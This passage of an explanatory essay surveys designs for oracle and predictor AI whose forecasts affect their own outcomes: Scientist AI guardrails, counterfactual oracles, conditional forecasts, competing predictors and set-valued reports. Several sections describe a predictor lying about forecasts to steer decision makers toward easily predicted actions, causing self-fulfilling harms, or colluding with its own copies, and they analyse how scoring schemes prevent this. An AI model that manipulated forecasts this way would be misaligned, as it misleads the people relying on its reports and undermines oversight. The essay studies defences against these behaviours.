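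Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If none is consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest to being so. A guardrail withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier version of the plan, in which the predictor could instead forecast what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect.

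Bengio and colleagues define invariance formally through symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable according to the prior, swapping them should make no difference to training. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A manipulative predictor could steer the number to 5 by favouring upward moves below 5 and downward moves above it. Consequence invariance prevents this, because any upward pull at 3 would require an equal downward pull at −3. It doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the world has. An imperfectly trained predictor may also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require invariance only of the training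 process.

The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of the specified harm above a chosen threshold despite the guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss among randomly initialised predictors. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The inequality follows easily if such a C_bad exists, so the important question is whether the product of R_shell and C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors and the training signal does not favour those errors. They cannot calculate either quantity directly. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data to cause harm, and that a perfectly honest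 predictor would stay below the threshold when used with the guardrail.

That last assumption matters most for self-fulfilling prophecies. A forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run is accurate if publishing it makes the chance 90%, so a predictor can cause the run without any coordinated errors. Only the scaffold and guardrail can prevent this, and only if their designers counted bank failures as a harm. The design moves the choice between fixed points out of the predictor and into code that people can inspect, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are better.

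### Testing a model for sensitivity to its influence

In a behavioural test proposed alongside the 2023 argument, an experimenter tells a model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The experimenter then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when told that people will follow its forecast, it may be choosing events that are easy to predict. The second condition is needed because a model might predict simple experiments anyway, if researchers usually run them. Even a clear difference would not reveal the cause, since the model could be predicting that people prefer to carry out simple suggestions.

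A search found no published run of this test on current models. The nearest study it found is *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026), which asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to forecast markets during two historical boom-and-bust cycles. Across four successive conditions, the models received increasing amounts of information about George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that prices shape the economic facts they are supposed to reflect and that forecasters are part of this loop. The study examines whether knowing about such feedback changes a model's forecasts, but the markets had already moved, so no forecast could make itself come true.

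## Changing the question or the way forecasts are scored

Users can also ask a predictor about something that its answer cannot affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. To reward accuracy on that question, its operators occasionally make the condition true:

1. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw decides whether people may read the answer.
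2. Usually they may. The operators switch the oracle off with a score of zero, and only then look at the answer.
3. Occasionally the draw hides the answer permanently. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its prediction of what will happen if the answer goes unread. Persuading or alarming readers cannot raise its score.

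In a toy experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which reacted to published forecasts as in the company example earlier. The network learned only from the hidden answers. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published answers, because publishing an accurate counterfactual forecast raised the profit by 30%. Without a forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25, so even a perfectly trained oracle would have a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 on its published answers.

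Under this design, if users ask whether a medical treatment will work and the draw hides the answer, someone must still test the treatment. Otherwise the oracle has no reason to answer such questions well. Users also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is slow if the draw rarely hides answers, although one hidden session can cover many questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model of the world that the system uses to choose them.

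That paper also notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. A counterfactual forecast suits this purpose because a warning describes what will happen if nobody heeds it. But Heitzig objects that the premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast no longer describes the situation they face. For example, a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know how safe the bank will be after the other depositors have read the forecast too.

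Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does forecast what will happen when people read its answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This limits how it can manipulate people, but announcing a forecast from the list can still make it come true. They therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when the oracle announces it.

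Users of a language model can try to describe in the prompt a world where people ignore its forecast, but Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI has already taken over. A better prompt would say that people had promised to ignore the forecast if a random number generator produced a certain number, and that it then produced that number. The promise is plausible, but the model might still infer that an AI had tampered with the generator. People in the predicted world might also take the unlikely number as evidence that they were living in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

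Hiding the forecast also does not stop other predictors from guessing it, and Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to exclude every such effect. They conclude that the model probably has to forecast a world with no powerful AI systems, which differs from reality much more than a world where one answer goes unread.

Asking only about the past prevents a forecast from causing the event, provided the model treats the event as earlier than the forecast. But this restricts what people can ask, and the model might still steer an imagined past towards its own creation or towards forecasts that similar models would also make.

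### A forecast for each possible response

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each possible action or circumstance, as climate scientists do when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios. Boeken and colleagues show how this can help with an example about Covid, in which a wave of infections always comes without social distancing and never comes with it. Policymakers impose distancing if the forecast chance of a wave exceeds 50%. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one prevents the wave and a low one lets it happen. But a forecaster can correctly say that the chance is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers then choose distancing, and the forecast for that choice comes true.

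Conditioning on the response removes the forecast's influence only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that response. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. Suppose some citizens read the Covid forecast and stay at home without waiting for an order. The chance of a wave without an order then still depends on the forecast, so the forecaster would have to condition on the citizens' behaviour too. In practice, it may be hard to show that the forecaster has accounted for every way the forecast affects the outcome.

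Even when a forecast affects the outcome only through people's response, the predictor can still influence which response they choose. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) describes this problem with an example in which action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 50% and action 2 with probability 25%. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast probability of a good outcome, then scores the predictor by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened after that action.

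An honest predictor has an expected score of −0.693, because the decision maker takes action 1, which has a 50% chance of success. If the predictor instead gives action 1 only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes action 2. The forecast for action 2 is accurate and its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.562. The false forecast for action 1 is never tested, because nobody takes that action.

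The same thing could happen in the intensive care unit described earlier. A patient's risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and the outcome is easier to predict at 90%. A predictor therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, so that doctors withhold it. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision maker who always follows the best forecast will take the best action.

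One solution is to choose actions at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that a predictor has a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action then makes the forecast for each action count equally on average, however rarely it is chosen. But the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it expected to save the patient. If it did so very rarely, a predictor would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from those cases.

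### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson keeps the decision maker's choice deterministic and uses at least two predictors instead. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy score minus its rival's:

$$S_1 = s(p_{1,a}, q_a) - s(p_{2,a}, q_a)$$

Here a is the action taken, q_a lists the true probabilities of its outcomes, p_1,a and p_2,a are the two forecasts for it, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. An easily predicted action raises both predictors' accuracy scores, so neither gains by steering the decision maker towards it. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the action taken.

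The decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If the rival is honest, understating action 1 no longer changes the decision, because the rival's 50% forecast still makes action 1 look best. Overstating action 2 does change the decision, but the exaggeration then lowers the predictor's expected score.

| Forecast | Expected score alone | Expected score against an honest rival |
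|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.693 | 0 |
| Action 1 understated at 20% | −0.562 | −0.223 |
| Action 2 overstated at 60% | −0.815 | −0.253 |

Hudson's main theorem is that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. An equilibrium here is a set of forecasts from which no predictor can gain by changing its own. Predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but they may have no incentive to be honest about them either. A very inaccurate forecast is still risky, because a rival could get that action chosen and gain from the error. A decision maker who needs reliable forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among them, leaving out any that are unacceptable.

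A decision maker who chooses the more favourable forecast each time ignores half the information. With two predictors, the decision maker can average the forecasts instead, if their preferences satisfy a standard condition of expected-utility theory. With three or more, one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others' lies, and the proof then requires that predictors can cooperate to correct a lie and profit from it.

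Another theorem shows that if a scoring rule treats outcomes alike and creates these incentives whatever the decision maker prefers, it must subtract the rivals' accuracy in this way. It can add only a term that the predictor's own forecast cannot change. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The possible actions also have to be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence what they order. A diner who is told they won't enjoy the meal may order something cheap and make the forecast come true. The diner could instead list every dish at every restaurant as a separate action. That list could be huge, but the diner can repeatedly divide it in half, ask what would happen if the final choice came from each half, and keep the half with the better forecast. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 dishes, and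 Hudson proved that this search preserves the incentives for honesty.

Hudson tested the scoring in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those whose forecast outcomes it preferred. The training gradient included each forecast's effect on the decision, which deliberately rewarded the predictors for influencing it.

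Without competition, the model became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's welfare stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's welfare both kept rising, whether the model competed against an identical copy or a slightly different version of itself, which Hudson produced by randomly disabling parts of the network.

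In the experiment mentioned earlier, competition removed learned manipulation faster than removing the reward did when the competitors were slightly different versions of one model. When they were identical copies, competition did only about as well as removing the reward, because the two methods then give almost the same gradients. The findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more predictors. However, the forecasts could affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice, so the experiments did not test what happens when people react in other ways.

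Two predictors cannot both gain from collusion, because their scores always add up to zero, but colluding need not lower their scores either. If both put action 1 at 20%, the decision maker takes action 2 and both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Such an agreement is unstable between independent predictors, since either could gain 0.223 by forecasting honestly. Two copies of one model might keep to it, however, if each predicts that the other's forecast will match its own. Hudson treats the rival's forecast as fixed during training, but as with any stop-gradient, this does not restrict what the trained model computes.

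Competition does not correct shared errors either. If both predictors sincerely but wrongly believe that action 1 has a 20% chance of success, the decision maker will take action 2 and may never discover the mistake.

The incentive to lie returns when one predictor knows more than the other. Suppose the rival knows nothing and puts both actions at 50%, and the decision maker averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor again puts action 1 at 20%, the averages are 35% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2. The decision maker takes action 2, and the informed predictor scores 0.131 instead of the zero it would have scored by being honest. In a project report on the funding website Manifund, Hudson wrote that private information had made no difference in the toy experiments, but that a general solution probably does not exist without unrealistic assumptions. Using two versions of one model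 gives the competitors the same information, but makes them more likely to share errors and to treat each other's forecasts as linked.

### Paying for good outcomes or for small errors

Hudson's theorem also assumes that the decision maker chooses in a particular way. Boeken and colleagues considered a single predictor and allowed people to respond to its conditional forecasts in any way. They proved that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees accuracy in this setting, even for the action that people take. For example, suppose that action 1 has a 10% chance of success and action 2 has a 50% chance, and that people take action 2 unless the forecast for action 1 is exactly 12%. If the predictor is honest, people take action 2, and its expected logarithmic score is −0.693. Announcing 12% for action 1 would raise that to −0.327. This reaction is contrived, but the theorem shows that guaranteeing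 accurate conditional forecasts with an ordinary scoring rule requires some assumption about how people use them.

Their first remedy assumes that the decision maker takes the action with the best expected result according to the forecast. The predictor's pay is the value of the actual result plus an accuracy bonus, which must be too small to make a worse action worth recommending. Suppose that in Othman and Sandholm's example a good outcome is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2. With a bonus based on the Brier score, an honest predictor earns 0.65 on average, while one that understates action 1's chance of a good outcome earns about 0.41.

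This approach works only if the decision maker can say how much they value each outcome and knows roughly how much the actions differ. It also rewards the predictor for bringing about chosen outcomes, which Hubinger and colleagues believe makes it an agent. A powerful predictor rewarded this way might gain by changing what people value or how they report it.

The second remedy scores only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, leaving out how predictable the outcome is. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but it can be estimated from repeated cases. For a yes-or-no event, if a forecast p applies to n similar cases and the event occurs in a share ȳ of them, the estimated squared error is

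$$(\bar y - p)^2 - \frac{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for the part of the gap due to chance. On average the result equals the true squared error, even with only two cases, so a predictor that minimises it will announce an accurate forecast if one exists. This holds even for an unconditional forecast that affects its own outcome. A hospital might have enough similar patients to use this method, but it doesn't work for forecasting whether a particular bank will fail, because that can happen only once and the method needs repeated cases.

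If bank runs could be repeated under the same forecast, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would each give an expected error of zero. The score would no longer favor the more predictable outcomes, but the predictor would still have to choose among the three forecasts.

### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Heitzig's solution is to let the oracle report a set of probabilities and to fix in advance which set it must report. Simply requiring the true probability to fall inside the set is not enough. The range from 0% to 100% always passes that test, and so does each single accurate forecast. Heitzig therefore also considers readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. If f(C) is the true probability after the oracle reports the set C, the set must satisfy

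$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, which must contain every probability that could result from readers adopting some part of C, and nothing else. The empty part counts too, and represents the oracle giving no answer. Adding values to a set can only add possible reactions, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle has to report that set.

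In the startup example, an announced chance of success of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate, and the chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. To find the smallest set, the oracle starts with 0.4 and adds the probability that announcing 0.4 would produce, about 0.31. It then adds the probabilities that announcing each combination of these values would produce, and repeats this step with the larger set. The result covers 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated points up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and announcing any single value between 0.1 and 0.8 produces a lower one.

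An alternative rule treats all the accurate forecasts equally by starting from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 as well as 0.4. The smallest set that contains them all is the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which includes the optimistic forecasts but gives the founder very little information. Requiring the original answer to be an unbroken interval would remove its gaps and give 0.10 to 0.40.

The choice of rule affects the startup's chance of success. In Heitzig's model, the founder reacts to the midpoint and width of the reported range. Announcing the smallest set would lower her chance of success to about 22%, while announcing 0.10 to 0.90 would leave it at about 41%, almost the same as if the oracle gave no answer. The choice between these results is therefore made by whoever selects the rule, not by the oracle.

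The calculation also requires the oracle to predict how people would react to many reports that it will never make. Code outside the predictor could run the search, as in the Scientist AI design, so that training would score the predictor only on ordinary probabilities. But each event reveals only how people reacted to the report they actually read. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the other reports, and errors in those estimates could change the published range without any outcome exposing them.
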